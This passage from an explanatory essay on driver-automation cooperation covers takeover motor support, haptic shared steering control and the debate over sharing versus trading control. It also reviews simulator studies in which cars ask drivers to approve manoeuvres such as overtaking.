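A red box around a crashed car shows the driver where it is, but the driver must still work out how far to turn the wheel. Nezami and colleagues point to studies with prolonged driving in which even fast responses were hectic and did not improve the outcome. If the remaining problem is with movement, a better windscreen display will not solve it.

The distinction between restoring information and restoring movement is less sharp than the proposal suggests, because information can reduce the demands on a driver's movements. A driver who learns that the road is wet can slow down, so that a clumsy turn of the wheel does less harm. A line on the windscreen showing a safe path might also guide the steering more directly than a warning does.

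Slowing down takes time, though. Braking from 108 to 54 kilometres per hour at a firm 3 m/s² takes 5 seconds and about 112 metres, so a driver who starts braking 2 seconds after the alert uses up a 7-second time budget. The case for motor support is strongest where there is no room to slow down first, because the driver then has to steer at a speed their hands may not be prepared for.

#### The car can read the driver's intention and support the movement

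König and colleagues want to combine close monitoring of the driver with "sensorimotor feedforward and feedback". Feedforward acts on a prediction. If the car predicts that the driver is about to move left around an obstacle, it could start to turn the wheel gently that way. Feedback responds to what the driver has already done, for example by resisting a turn that is becoming too sharp.

Feedforward is only as good as the estimate behind it. Suppose that 30 per cent of drivers who take over at a certain point intend to change lanes to the left, and the rest intend to brake in their lane. A slight turn of the wheel to the left appears in 80 per cent of the lane changes. It also appears in 20 per cent of the other cases, because drivers who have just taken over steer unsteadily. The probability that a driver who turns the wheel slightly to the left wants to change lanes is then

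(0.30 × 0.80) ÷ (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20) ≈ 0.63

The car would help more than a third of these drivers do something they did not intend. If the other drivers steered so steadily that only 5 per cent of them made such a turn, the probability would rise to 0.87. These figures are invented, but in general the drivers who most need help with their movements are those whose movements are hardest to interpret. A glance in the left mirror would add useful evidence, but many drivers in the BMW simulator changed lanes without a proper check.

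A driver's intention can also be wrong. If a driver means to pull out into a lane where another car is coming up fast, a system that helps carry out that action will help cause a crash, so it should resist instead. To determine when to help and when to resist, the car must be able to assess the traffic rather well, which raises the question of why it handed over control at all.

Whether a car can support the driver's steering during a takeover depends on why it hands over control. A car that has lost its view of the lane in heavy rain can't help, because it can't detect where the road goes. But a car's sensors and steering still work when it reaches the end of the stretch on which it is allowed to drive itself, or when it detects every cone at roadworks but can't determine which of two sets of lane markings applies. In these cases, the driver could make the decision and the car could help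 carry it out. Motor support is therefore plausible for some takeovers, but close to impossible when a failure leaves the car without reliable sensors.

Some support doesn't require the car to infer the driver's intentions. For the driver who let go of the wheel at 54 kilometres per hour and takes it back at 108, a car with electronically adjustable steering could turn the front wheels only a quarter as far for a given movement of the driver's hands. According to the simple formula for sideways acceleration, the car would then respond as it did before the automated stretch. But the driver would have to turn the wheel four times as far to swerve around something, and the car would later have to return to its normal steering without causing the same surprise again. The car could also support the driver through forces on the steering wheel, an approach that has been tested in experiments for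 much longer.

#### Research should turn to joint action

König and colleagues hope to shift research from "only visual aids" to full sensorimotor assistance. That description is a little unfair to the field as it stood in 2020, because researchers had been testing steering wheels that transmit forces between driver and automation since at least 2001, and work on H-Mode had appeared by 2009. The preprint's more distinctive idea is to use such support in the seconds after a takeover request and to base it on the driver's intention.

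The group built a tool that could test whether motor support helps drivers. The virtual-reality toolkit that Nezami and colleagues published, with the same thirteen authors as the preprint, includes software for sending forces to a gaming steering wheel, as well as displays on the windscreen. For the published description, eleven users judged how easy the software was to work with, but this did not test the effect of motor support. The 2024 experiment compared spoken and visual warnings, not help with steering, so its results neither support nor undermine the preprint's central claim.

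### Whether a machine can be a partner

One may object that a car can't cooperate because it follows a program and has no goals of its own, so calling it a partner is at best a figure of speech. Two people who carry a piano upstairs both want it to arrive undamaged, and each knows that the other wants this too. A lane-keeping system doesn't share a goal with the driver in this way.

Hoc's definition requires less than this. Each agent must pursue goals, but for a machine this can mean just that it acts to bring about a certain state, such as the car being in the centre of the lane. Some philosophers also treat the mental demands of cooperation as a matter of degree, ranging from simple forms, such as attending to the same thing together, to forming a joint plan and thinking about each other's thoughts. A car could manage some of the simpler forms without having a mind.

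This reply works for engineering purposes. The driver's safety depends on whether the car yields when the driver steers around a cyclist, not on whether the car cares about the cyclist. But a driver who thinks of the car as a partner could wrongly expect it to show a human partner's good sense in situations that the designers did not foresee. A human partner who sees that a plan is about to end badly will usually drop it, while a lane-keeping system may follow old lane markings into a barrier because it only keeps the car between the markings.

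Ben Shneiderman, an American computer scientist, has long argued that people should regard computers as tools rather than teammates, because responsibility belongs to humans. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) reports that he also objects to the phrase "human in the loop" because it puts the machine at the centre and the person at the edge. He would rather put the computers in the loop and the humans at the centre.

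Wilson and colleagues would drop the loop metaphor for most systems that make decisions. They trace it to diagrams of remotely operated machines, in which information flows from sensors to a controller and instructions flow back to motors. An automated system that decides about a loan or a patient has no such return path. They argue that calling its human reviewer "in the loop" sounds reassuring but hides whether that person can change anything. They call this humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing. They also note that a European proposal on AI liability, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role. This could have given companies an incentive to describe their systems as having a human in the loop.

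Their complaint about the metaphor applies less to steering, where there really is a loop, but quite well to a driver who only presses "yes" when the car proposes to overtake. If that driver has two seconds to decide and can't see the lane behind, the approval adds little safety, but it makes it easy to say afterwards that the driver agreed. Wilson and colleagues mention only in passing that the word "collaboration" may make people think of machines as human, but their worry about accountability also applies to "partner" and "teammate", since partners normally share the blame.

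Names affect expectations. Walch and colleagues cite Banks and others, who analysed a fatal 2016 Tesla crash and argued that the name "Autopilot" encourages misplaced trust and that the error was the designer's rather than the driver's. A carmaker that advertised a "co-driver" would run the same risk.

Defenders of cooperation can drop the word "teammate" and keep the design, because Hoc's definition and the four requirements don't depend on it. Responsibility itself is a harder problem. When driver and car trade control, investigators can in principle find out who was in control at the moment of a crash. When both steer at the same time, or one proposes an action and the other approves it, neither may have been in sole control. It also becomes harder to make sure that people know which tasks the computer is handling, as Bainbridge warned they must, and someone has to decide in advance who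 is responsible for what. This is a drawback of cooperation, but it gives no reason to think that drivers would steer worse with support.

### If cars stop needing drivers

Cooperation also requires the driver's attention, and people want Level 3 cars largely so that they can do something else. Huang and colleagues note that collaborative control and shared decisions can make automated cars more acceptable, but that constant interaction keeps drivers on alert, which raises anxiety and takes away the benefit of doing other things. Short exchanges about manoeuvres would disturb a driver who is reading less than continuous shared steering would, but they would also do less to keep the driver's hands ready.

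A more radical objection is that better automation will make the question pointless. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several American cities, and nobody in them has to be ready to steer. If private cars reach the same standard everywhere, cooperation will have been useful only for a short transitional period.

Cooperation might even become harmful as automated cars improve. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI systems worked on a task together. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Adding people lowered performance when the AI was better than they were, but the combination brought gains when it was not. The combination did worse on decisions and better on creative tasks. If driving follows this pattern, a driver's help will be worth less as the car improves,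 and drivers who can veto or push against a very good automated car may make it less safe.

The survey covered decision systems rather than vehicles, so its result may not apply to driving. Its comparison also assumes that one could leave the task to the better of the two, whereas a Level 3 car needs the driver when it can't or isn't allowed to continue alone. Still, the result suggests that drivers should take part where they have knowledge or abilities that the car lacks, and not simply to keep them busy.

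Autonomy also depends on the task. Johnson and colleagues cite the DARPA Urban Challenge, a competition in which driverless vehicles had to find their way around a given course. The vehicles were fully autonomous on that course, but they could not have gone to the shop for groceries. Similarly, a car that needs no help in a mapped city may need some on a mountain road in snow. Cars also commonly stay in use for more than a decade, so those that rely on a human driver will share the road with more capable ones for a long time.

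These arguments do not justify cooperation in cars that can handle every situation or stop safely by themselves. Passengers in such cars may still want to choose the route or ask for a slower ride, but they don't need to be familiar with the traffic or the steering.

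## Haptic shared control of the steering wheel

A car that still needs a driver could use haptic shared control ("haptic" means relating to touch), in which the driver keeps steering while the car adds its own force to the steering wheel. Each can detect the other's force. The front wheels still follow the steering wheel, so the driver feels every correction the car makes and can overrule it by pushing harder.

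Many assistance systems switch off when the driver overrides them. *Haptics based multi-level collaborative steering control for automated driving* suggests that this all-or-nothing operation gives drivers the impression that the car can replace them, which encourages misuse.

### A spring between driver and car

The car first works out how far the steering wheel should be turned. In 2005, Griffiths and Gillespie, in *Sharing Control Between Human and Automation Using Haptic Interface*, described a simulator in which the car aimed for a point on the centre line 10 metres ahead. At the simulator's constant speed of 24 kilometres per hour, that point was about one and a half seconds away. A motor then pulled the steering wheel towards the angle that would take the car there, as if a spring connected the two:

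torque = stiffness × (car's target angle − actual angle)

Torque is turning force, measured in newton-metres (N·m). Suppose the car's target is straight ahead, but the driver holds the wheel 8 degrees to the left to give a cyclist more room. At a stiffness of 0.2 N·m per degree, the motor pushes back with 1.6 N·m. On a steering wheel 38 centimetres across, this feels like a weight of about 860 grams hanging from the rim. At 0.05 N·m per degree, it pushes back with 0.4 N·m, which feels like about 210 grams.

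Griffiths and Gillespie used an even softer spring of about 0.02 N·m per degree, which would give 0.17 N·m in this example. They capped the torque at 0.82 N·m so that drivers could always overpower it.

A driver's arms behave somewhat like a spring too, and tensing the muscles makes that spring stiffer. If we ignore the tyres' tendency to straighten the wheel, it settles where the two torques balance:

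wheel angle = (driver's stiffness × driver's angle + car's stiffness × car's angle) ÷ (driver's stiffness + car's stiffness)

The table applies this to a driver who aims for 8 degrees while the car aims for 0. The stiffness values for the driver's arms are invented.

| Driver's arms | Car's spring | Where the wheel settles |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed (0.1 N·m per degree) | Stiff (0.2) | 2.7 degrees |
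| Relaxed (0.1) | Soft (0.05) | 5.3 degrees |
| Tensed (0.4) | Stiff (0.2) | 5.3 degrees |

The stiffness of the car's spring therefore determines how strongly the car influences the steering. Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, call this the "level of haptic authority". With no stiffness the driver steers manually, and with a spring too stiff for anyone to overpower, the car is in effect automated. Designers can choose any value in between, though Abbink and colleagues found that most had apparently chosen one by trial and error.

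In a related design, the car adds its own steering to the driver's without moving the wheel to match. Abbink and colleagues expect this to make drivers worse at judging how the vehicle responds, because the same wheel movement has different effects at different times. This is a serious drawback for drivers who may have to steer alone at short notice.

### Tight and loose reins

H-Mode, the design named after a horse and its rider, limits the stiffness to two settings. With a loose rein, the driver holds the controls lightly and the car's spring is stiff, so the car does most of the steering. With a tight rein, the spring is soft and the driver does most of the steering. In the cyclist example, changing from a loose to a tight rein might lower the stiffness from 0.2 to 0.05 N·m per degree.

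Abbink and colleagues describe a version of H-Mode that Goodrich and others built for a flight simulator. The pilot can switch from a loose rein to a tight rein by pushing firmly for a while, without having to find a button, and the automation can later offer or start the change back. But until the push has lasted long enough for the system to treat it as deliberate, the pilot is working against the stiff spring. In a car, this delay might use up much of the time available for a swerve. Flemisch and colleagues had adapted H-Mode for cars by 2008, but there were still few published experiments in 2011.

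### Better lane-keeping and missed obstacles

Griffiths and Gillespie had eleven people drive along a winding road, with and without the spring. The participants had to follow the centre line and steer around cylinders that stood on it. The automation could not detect the cylinders, and the researchers told participants that they alone were responsible for avoiding them.

Between cylinders, drivers stayed about 30 per cent closer to the line with the spring than without it. But of the 330 cylinders that the group had to pass in each condition, they hit about nine (2.8 per cent) with the spring and about two (0.57 per cent) without it.

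In a second test, the screen stayed blank unless participants pressed a key for a one-second view of the road. With the spring, they asked for 29 per cent fewer views but hit 6.4 per cent of the cylinders, compared with 1.8 per cent without it. In a third test, they had to identify which of three loudspeakers had played a tone, and the spring made them 18 milliseconds faster on average. The difference in collisions in that test was too small to rule out chance.

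Griffiths and Gillespie count the reduced need to look at the road as a benefit. It helps if drivers use the freed attention to watch the traffic, but looking less at the road is also one way drivers become unfamiliar with it. The cylinders were a harsh test because they stood exactly where the spring was pulling the car. Even so, drivers who had their hands on the wheel and knew the system's limits hit more of the obstacles the car could not detect.

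Abbink, Mulder and Boer also tested 42 drivers on simulated bends. Compared with manual driving, haptic shared control reduced the largest deviation from the intended path by 11 per cent, and drivers reversed the direction of the wheel 16 per cent less often. Full automation reduced the largest deviation by 35 per cent, so it would be the better choice if accuracy were the aim. The argument for shared control depends on what happens when the car can't steer itself.

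Lane-keeping is also the easiest task to share because the driver and the car usually have the same goal. But a driver who changes lanes has to push against a spring that is still pulling towards the old lane. Tsoi and others dealt with this by having the car switch its target to the new lane when traffic allowed and the driver pushed hard enough. Abbink and colleagues compare the feeling to pushing the car over a hill, which becomes less steep when the driver uses the indicator. Drivers could change lanes comfortably and kept the benefits of lane-keeping support.

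Della Penna and others went further for sudden obstacles. Their system softened the spring around the angle that would take the car into the obstacle, and in very urgent cases made the stiffness negative. At a stiffness of −0.05 N·m per degree, a driver who has turned 4 degrees to the left of the collision course feels a torque of 0.2 N·m pulling further left. The driver chooses the side, and the car then helps complete the manoeuvre and limits overshoot.

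In a simulator, this system reduced crashes and shortened response times by at least 100 milliseconds compared with manual driving, which is 3 metres of travel at 108 kilometres per hour. The system is close to what König and colleagues at Osnabrück proposed, and it avoids part of the problem of predicting intentions because the car waits for the driver to begin. However, the car has to detect the obstacle, and the driver's first movement has to be in a safe direction.

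### When the guidance stops

De Winter and Dodou argued in 2011 that performance in routine driving is not what matters most for safety, and asked what happens in a dangerous situation if the driver and car disagree or the guidance suddenly disappears.

In a 2008 experiment, Flemisch and colleagues simulated a sensor failure just before a bend. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) report in *Shared control versus traded control in driving* that everyone whose car had been driving itself went off the road, while drivers with haptic shared control stayed in their lane.

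The same three researchers had published a more detailed test in 2015. Thirty-two people drove a simulated single-lane road at 100 kilometres per hour under five conditions, each lasting a little over seven minutes. One condition had no guidance, and two had continuous guidance, at normal and double strength. In the other two, the car helped only when it predicted that the driver would soon be more than half a metre from the lane centre. In one of these, it stopped helping when the predicted distance fell below half a metre, and in the other it continued until the distance fell below 10 centimetres.

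Near the end of each drive, the guidance stopped without warning 41 metres before a bend. The table compares this bend with an identical one earlier in the drive. Distances in the table are averages across drivers, in centimetres from the lane centre.

| Guidance | Average distance before the shutdown | Largest distance in the earlier bend | Largest distance in the bend after the shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
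| None | 23 | 44 | 46 |
| Only beyond half a metre | 21 | 42 | 46 |
| From half a metre back to 10 cm | 19 | 37 | 48 |
| Continuous | 16 | 34 | 56 |
| Continuous, double strength | 14 | 27 | 68 |

People drove better with stronger guidance, but they also drove worse just after losing it. A car 1.8 metres wide would have 90 centimetres to spare on each side of this lane. After losing the strongest guidance, drivers used an average of 68 centimetres of that margin, and some used more. The decline was brief and occurred even though the researchers had told participants that the system might shut down.

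The drivers had learned to steer with guidance, so their movements no longer suited the car without it. This resembles the loss of steering calibration after automated driving, but on a smaller scale. Guidance that worked only outside the tolerance band produced no clear after-effect. The simpler version of this guidance was active for only 2.8 per cent of the time, so those drivers had been steering without guidance almost all the time.

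The researchers thought the after-effects less dangerous than driving without continuous guidance. They pointed out that, even after losing the strongest guidance, drivers came no closer than 3.7 seconds to crossing a line on average, whereas manual drivers had come within 2.4 seconds earlier in the drive. This comparison understates the danger of the after-effects because the manual figure is the minimum over almost 11 kilometres, while the other is the minimum over 389 metres. In the bend, manual drivers stayed at least 5.2 seconds from the line.

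Drivers also varied in how they used the strongest guidance, with some resisting it and others almost letting go of the wheel. Letting go completely would have kept the car an average of 16 centimetres from the lane centre, closer than people managed by hand, so there was little reason to keep steering. A spring stiff enough to be very useful can therefore leave drivers out of the loop, which shared control was meant to prevent.

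### Handing over gradually

Since an abrupt loss of guidance causes errors, a car could return control by softening the spring over several seconds. The relaxed driver in the earlier example aims for 8 degrees while the car aims for 0. With the spring at full stiffness, the wheel settles at 2.7 degrees. At half stiffness it settles at 4 degrees, and with no spring it reaches 8. As the spring softens, the driver can feel how the car responds and adjust.

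This would suit a planned handover at the end of a motorway stretch. It would work much less well if a crashed car blocked the lane and the automation had not detected it, because the spring would resist the driver's steering most in the first second. The driver could overcome the resistance by tensing their arms, but would then oversteer if the spring softened while they were still pushing.

Few experiments have compared sharing and trading control, and fewer still concern the takeover. Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020), in *Who's the Boss?*, compared three ways of changing who is in control. The driver pressed a button, the car took over when it anticipated a collision, or the driver gained and gave up control by tensing or relaxing their muscles on a shared wheel. Participants were often unwilling to let go of the wheel and leave the steering to the automation. This is a problem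 when the car needs to swerve by itself, but it also suggests that people with their hands on the wheel don't readily disengage from driving.

### The debate over sharing and trading

De Winter and Abbink argued about traded and shared control in front of their students for about ten years before they published the debate with Petermeijer. They start from six pitfalls of automation: lost awareness of the situation or the system's mode, loss of skill, workload that is too low and then suddenly too high, riskier behaviour, misuse and disuse. Abbink thinks these follow from the decision to trade control. He argues that if the driver and the same automation steered together, the driver would stay involved and could feel the system approaching its limits. De Winter thinks sharing control keeps the driver's errors and adds new problems.

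#### Conflicting forces

A driver who disagrees with the car has to push against the force it applies to the steering wheel. De Winter argues that better prediction of the driver's intentions can reduce such conflicts but never remove them, and that annoyed drivers will switch the system off. Abbink replies that the car can learn from the driver's corrections and adapt its path.

Experiments give Abbink some support. *Reducing conflicts in haptic shared control during curve negotiation* describes a controller that followed each driver's way of taking bends. Sixteen people drove manually on the first day so that the researchers could measure their style. On the second day, objective measures of acceptance were higher both with this controller and with a version fitted to the average driver. A path that resembles human driving may therefore matter more than one fitted to the individual driver.

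Drivers can also disagree with the automation when control is traded. In a test-track study that Petermeijer cites, the same automation steered uncomfortably close to a parked car. Drivers with traded control took over, which switched the automation off. Those with shared control could steer away without switching it off, but had to push against the wheel. They preferred shared control, at least in this situation.

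#### Attention and mode confusion

Abbink expects drivers to stay aware of the traffic because they are physically involved in steering. Petermeijer finds this plausible but sees little evidence for it, and warns that after long use drivers could keep their hands on the wheel without paying attention. The drivers who missed cylinders in the Michigan simulator, and those who nearly let go of the wheel in Delft, give some reason for concern.

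Drivers may also fail to notice whether the system is on. The torque is close to zero when driver and car agree, and zero when the system has switched itself off. A disagreement of 1 degree produces only 0.05 N·m if torque rises by that amount per degree, which a driver might not feel. De Winter concludes that drivers can't tell from force alone which mode the car is in. Losing the force can be easier to notice. In the 2015 experiment, participants usually said after the drive that they had realised continuous guidance had shut down, but most did not notice when guidance that acted only outside the tolerance band stopped. A display of the system's status would help, provided drivers look at it.

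#### Speed and skill

Drivers may use a safety improvement to drive faster. De Winter cites a simulator study by Melman and others in which people on a narrow road averaged 113.3 kilometres per hour with shared steering and 105.7 without it, while staying only 1.3 centimetres closer to the lane centre. Since braking distance grows with the square of speed, they would need about 15 per cent more distance to brake to a stop at the higher speed. Abbink accepts this but thinks design can solve it. In the same study, drivers did not speed up when the guidance faded above a set speed.

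The dispute about skill is harder to settle. Abbink reasons that people who keep steering will keep their skill. De Winter answers that, in studies of motor learning, physically guiding people's movements often fails to help them learn and may hinder them. But learning a new skill is different from keeping an old one, and nobody has followed drivers for long enough to compare the effects of shared and traded control. Abbink and colleagues wrote in 2011 that the expected benefits for skill, awareness and error detection were unproven.

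#### Emergencies

De Winter's strongest evidence comes from another simulator study by Bhardwaj and others, in which a pedestrian suddenly appeared. When the automation worked properly, automatic steering that took no input from the driver always avoided the pedestrian, but shared control sometimes hit the pedestrian because it still depended on the driver to steer correctly. When the automation steered wrongly, shared control gave drivers a chance to correct it.

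De Winter considers 1,000 emergencies in which the automation steers correctly 990 times and into oncoming traffic 10 times. He estimates 10 collisions with automatic steering, 55 with stiff shared control and 228 with soft shared control. He calculates that automatic steering would lead to fewer collisions than shared control even if it were right only 75 per cent of the time.

Abbink would leave emergency systems out of the debate. Automatic braking acts only at the last moment, for instance when a collision is less than 0.8 seconds away, and nobody relies on it to follow another car. De Winter objects that this excludes the best counterexample by definition. Abbink seems right about unfamiliarity, because a system that acts for a second once a year gives drivers no reason to stop watching the road. But it doesn't follow that sharing control is better during the emergency itself. A car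 could share control in ordinary driving and still steer alone in an emergency, though a driver gripping the wheel might then resist the car's steering.

De Winter's estimate also covers only real emergencies. A car that can overrule its driver may sometimes detect a pedestrian who isn't there, and a sudden swerve could then cause a collision that was otherwise unlikely. Because cars are so seldom in emergencies, even rare false detections could change the result.

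#### Where the two sides agree

Petermeijer proposes that the choice should depend on how complex the surroundings are. On a simple road, the automation can detect its limits early and give the driver plenty of time to take over, so trading works. In moderately complex traffic, the automation may fail without warning, and a driver who is already steering can correct it. In a crowded city centre, even shared control may have to give way to manual driving. Petermeijer illustrates this with hypothetical curves of expected performance.

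Abbink's more practical rule is that driver and car should share control as long as the driver is responsible for stepping in at any time, and trade it once the manufacturer takes responsibility while the automation is on. This is close to the boundary between Level 2 and Level 3. Under this rule, the two sides disagree less about Level 3 than their language suggests. They mainly disagree about Level 2, where drivers must watch a system that rarely fails if control is traded. The evidence on monitoring favours Abbink at Level 2, although it shows the weakness of trading control more clearly than the long-term success of sharing it.

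### Adjusting authority to risk and to the driver

A fixed stiffness is a compromise because a stiffer spring prevents more errors but causes more conflicts. In *Haptic shared steering control with an adaptive level of authority*, Zwaan, Petermeijer and Abbink (2019) therefore made the stiffness depend on how soon the car would cross a lane marking. A car 60 centimetres from the line and drifting towards it at 0.2 metres per second has 3 seconds left. At 0.6 metres per second it has 1 second, so the spring becomes stiffer.

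In one version, the spring stiffened in both directions. In the other, it stiffened only towards the nearby line, so a driver could steer back to the centre without extra resistance. Fourteen people tried both in a simulator. Their safety margins were similar to those with a permanently stiff spring, but they didn't have to push as hard in conflicts. An earlier design that stiffened the spring with distance from the lane centre had made conflicts worse, because it increased the resistance when drivers held a safe position to one side.

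More recent models also consider what the driver can contribute. *DEV*, the 2025 framework that rates driver involvement from 0 to 1, gives the car a similar rating for the automation it has available. What each lacks is its deficit, and the framework combines the two:

cumulative deficit = driver's deficit + car's deficit − 1

Suppose a tired driver scores 0.4 and the car scores 0.8. Their deficits are 0.6 and 0.2, and subtracting 1 from the sum gives a total of −0.2, so together they have more than enough capacity. If heavy rain reduces the car's score to 0.3, the total rises to 0.3 and they can no longer do the whole task between them. The car should stop safely before that happens. When there is capacity to spare, the framework would turn assistance features on or off to keep the risk low, and would involve the driver more as the road becomes more complex.

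Adding the driver's capacity to the car's assumes that each can make up for what the other lacks. If the driver is looking away and the car's camera can't see through the rain, each may have half the necessary capacity, but neither can see the road. *DEV* acknowledges that its calculation assumes perfect cooperation. It also has no established way to measure the ratings and has not been tested in an experiment.

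*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a more specific model, which predicts how well a driver will control the car in the first seconds after a takeover so that the car can help if necessary. The model represents three features of a driver who has just resumed driving: errors in judging distance, a strong reaction to objects that approach quickly, and a delay between deciding and acting.

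The model estimates these characteristics separately for each driver. As the driver steers and brakes, it compares those actions with what many simulated drivers would have done, and gives more weight to the simulated drivers that match. If the driver responds late, for example, the model raises its estimate of the driver's delay and uses the new estimate to predict where the car will go.

In an experiment with 41 people and a real vehicle linked to a simulation, this model detected more of the hazardous takeovers, and detected them earlier, than versions that did not adapt. Its estimates also changed in step with drivers' eye movements, which suggests that the estimates reflect something about the driver's state and don't merely fit the steering data.

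Sun and colleagues' model predicts when a driver needs help but does not specify how the car should give it. A haptic system could use this prediction to stiffen the spring for a driver who is about to oversteer and soften it for one who is coping well. This might not work, because the added force would change the movements from which the model estimates the driver's state. The model might misclassify a driver who tenses against the wheel as one who is steering badly.

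### Hands on the wheel

All of these systems require the driver's hands to be on the wheel. A driver who is holding a book can't feel torque on the steering wheel, so haptic shared control can't keep a Level 3 driver ready during a non-driving task. It can begin only when the driver's hands return to the wheel, a second or two after the alert. By then, the driver has already lost the steering practice that sharing control was supposed to preserve.

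Abbink accepts this limit, and points out that Level 2 drivers with traded control aren't supposed to do other things either, so sharing control takes away little that they are allowed to do. But many people want automation so that they can take their hands off the wheel, and a carmaker that asks them to keep steering has to persuade them that a small reduction in effort is worth paying for.

Requiring drivers to touch the wheel made no difference in the test-track experiment, so contact alone isn't enough either. But those drivers were only touching a wheel that the car was turning for them, while haptic shared control with a soft spring requires them to steer. It is still unknown how soft the spring must be to keep people involved for hours, rather than the few minutes of a typical experiment.

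## Asking the driver for a decision instead of a takeover

The car can also keep steering and braking while the driver supplies only what it lacks, such as a decision or a look at the road. Unlike shared steering, this can work when the driver is holding a book. Walch and Weber (2018), in *Cooperate Rather Than Hand Over*, argue that it suits out-of-the-loop drivers better than a takeover because they never have to control the car. Drivers who have lost the feel of the steering can't swerve too sharply if they aren't steering. But they may still know little about the traffic, and they need that knowledge as much to make a decision as to steer.

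### Four things a driver can contribute

Suppose an automated car is stuck behind a slow lorry. Its driver could help in several ways:

- Choose a manoeuvre, such as overtaking, from a menu. The car then plans it and carries it out.
- Approve or refuse a manoeuvre that the car proposes.
- Look where the sensors can't, for instance past the lorry at the oncoming lane.
- Point out a road user whose behaviour the car should anticipate, such as a van that is about to pull out.

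Winner and Hakuli proposed Conduct-by-Wire in 2006. On a motorway, the driver regularly uses a menu to select the next manoeuvre, such as changing lanes or continuing as before. *How to Design Human-Vehicle Cooperation for Automated Driving* (2024), a review by Peintner and colleagues, notes that these drivers must stay alert and are never completely out of the loop. Conduct-by-Wire therefore suits people who want to direct the car without steering it, but not people who want to read during the drive. In the other designs described here, the driver helps only occasionally.

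Approving a maneuver often involves checking the road as well, and a driver can either choose badly or miss a hazard. When the car proposes a detour, the driver is mainly stating a preference, and a poor choice adds a few minutes to the trip. But approving overtaking on a country road also tells the car that nothing is coming, so a mistake could cause a head-on collision.

### Choosing among the car's proposals

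In *Towards Cooperative Driving*, Walch, Sieber and colleagues (2016) designed a procedure for a car that can't decide what to do. The car alerts the driver, explains the problem and offers one or more solutions. If the driver picks one, the car carries it out. If the driver declines or doesn't answer, the car issues a takeover request, and if the driver doesn't take over, it stops.

A simulator study tested the idea with 32 people, mostly students, who each completed 12 trials. Participants watched film trailers for two to four minutes while the car drove at 80 kilometres per hour towards a broken-down vehicle just beyond a side road. At 200 metres, the car showed an alert for four seconds and began slowing to 40 kilometres per hour. It then offered to turn into the side road or hand over control. In half the conditions, it also offered to pass the obstacle. In a third of the trials, a road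 sign made the car's proposals unlawful, so the correct response was to take over.

Participants accepted 238 of 256 lawful proposals (93 per cent) and 19 of 128 unlawful ones (15 per cent). Ten people made all the mistakes, and three of them said they had misunderstood the sign. Most participants were evidently checking the proposals, but the researchers had told them that some might break traffic rules, and violations counted against them in a competition for a voucher. A driver whose car has made only sensible proposals for a year has much less reason to check.

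Participants also took a long time to decide, needing 10.5 seconds on average to respond to an unlawful proposal when the time budget was 18 seconds. If the budget started with the alert, 4 + 10.5 = 14.5 seconds had passed before a typical driver chose to take over, which left about 3.5 seconds for the takeover. This wasn't dangerous in the experiment because the car would stop behind the obstacle by itself. In a car that couldn't, asking the driver first would have used up most of the time available for a takeover.

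Twenty-six of the 32 participants preferred to let the car carry out its proposals. Several of them said they would rather take over when the situation was unclear.

### Overtaking when a slow car blocks the view

Walch, Woide and colleagues (2019), in *Cooperative Overtaking*, tested a harder decision, in which the driver had to provide information about the traffic. On a two-lane country road, their simulated car worked as follows:

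1. The car, travelling at 100 kilometres per hour, detects a vehicle 200 metres ahead that is doing only 70. The driver is busy with a memory task on the touchscreen.
2. The car slows down and follows at a distance of 18 metres. The slower vehicle now blocks the sensors' view of oncoming traffic.
3. The memory task disappears from the touchscreen and a question replaces it: "Would you like to overtake?"
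4. The driver looks at the road and the mirrors, and presses a button if it is safe. Otherwise, the driver waits and the car keeps following.
5. The car signals and moves towards the oncoming lane, which takes two to three seconds. As it moves out, its sensors can see further ahead.
6. If the driver or the car detects an oncoming vehicle during this time, either can cancel, and the car returns to its lane. If not, it completes the manoeuvre without further help.

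The researchers compared two kinds of button. With one, drivers clicked once to approve and again to cancel. With the other, they held the button down until the car had changed lanes, and cancelled by letting go.

Thirty-two people, with an average age of 24, each overtook 12 times. There was no oncoming traffic when the car asked for approval, and they gave it after 2.5 seconds on average. Then, without warning, the researchers added an oncoming vehicle. It was 246 metres away and travelling at 100 kilometres per hour when the question appeared.

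| Response to the oncoming vehicle | Participants |
|---|---|
| Waited until it had passed, then approved | 8 |
| Approved too early, but cancelled without the car's help | 4 |
| Approved too early, and the car had to abort at least once | 20 |

Seven of the last group approved too early again after the car had aborted, so it had to abort a second time.

The two vehicles were approaching each other at 170 kilometres per hour (47 metres per second) and would have met after about 5 seconds, so drivers had to wait only a little longer than usual. Half of the approvals that the car had to abort came when the other vehicle was still more than about 87 metres away. At that distance the vehicles were 1.8 seconds from meeting, which is less time than the lane change takes. Some of the later approvals may have been less reckless than they seem, because a driver can reasonably begin to pull out just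 as an oncoming vehicle is about to pass.

Most drivers did look at the road ahead, according to the eye tracker, though only 6 of 27 looked in the rear-view mirror before approving. They may simply have been unable to see the oncoming vehicle. On a straight road, the driver's line of sight passes the left edge of the vehicle in front, and similar triangles give the distance to which the middle of the oncoming lane is visible:

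visible distance = distance to the vehicle in front × (sideways distance from eye to middle of oncoming lane ÷ sideways distance from eye to edge of vehicle in front)

A driver whose eyes are 20 metres behind the vehicle in front and 0.4 metres left of the middle of the lane can see 20 × (3.1 ÷ 0.5) = 124 metres of the oncoming lane, assuming that the lanes are 3.5 metres wide and the vehicle in front is 1.8 metres wide and centred in its lane. An approaching vehicle that starts 246 metres away would stay hidden for about 2.6 seconds, roughly as long as participants had usually taken to approve. Drivers can sometimes see over or through a car, so the real view may be better, but someone following this closely sees little more than the sensors detect.

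Walch and colleagues chose the short following distance to provoke mistakes, and several participants complained about it. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often drivers would make this mistake on real roads. Still, three quarters of the participants failed to wait when they couldn't see whether the road was clear.

The researchers recommend the hold-down button because participants cancelled after a median of 0.12 seconds when they only had to let go, versus 2.04 seconds when they had to click again. Letting go should be faster than finding a button, but the medians come from only five cancellations with the hold-down button and three with the second click. The researchers had discarded four releases, at about 0.15 seconds, as touchscreen faults because no vehicle was coming. Some of the remaining cancellations may have been faults too, since a driver can hardly notice a vehicle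 after pressing the button and respond within 0.12 seconds.

### Moving sideways to see

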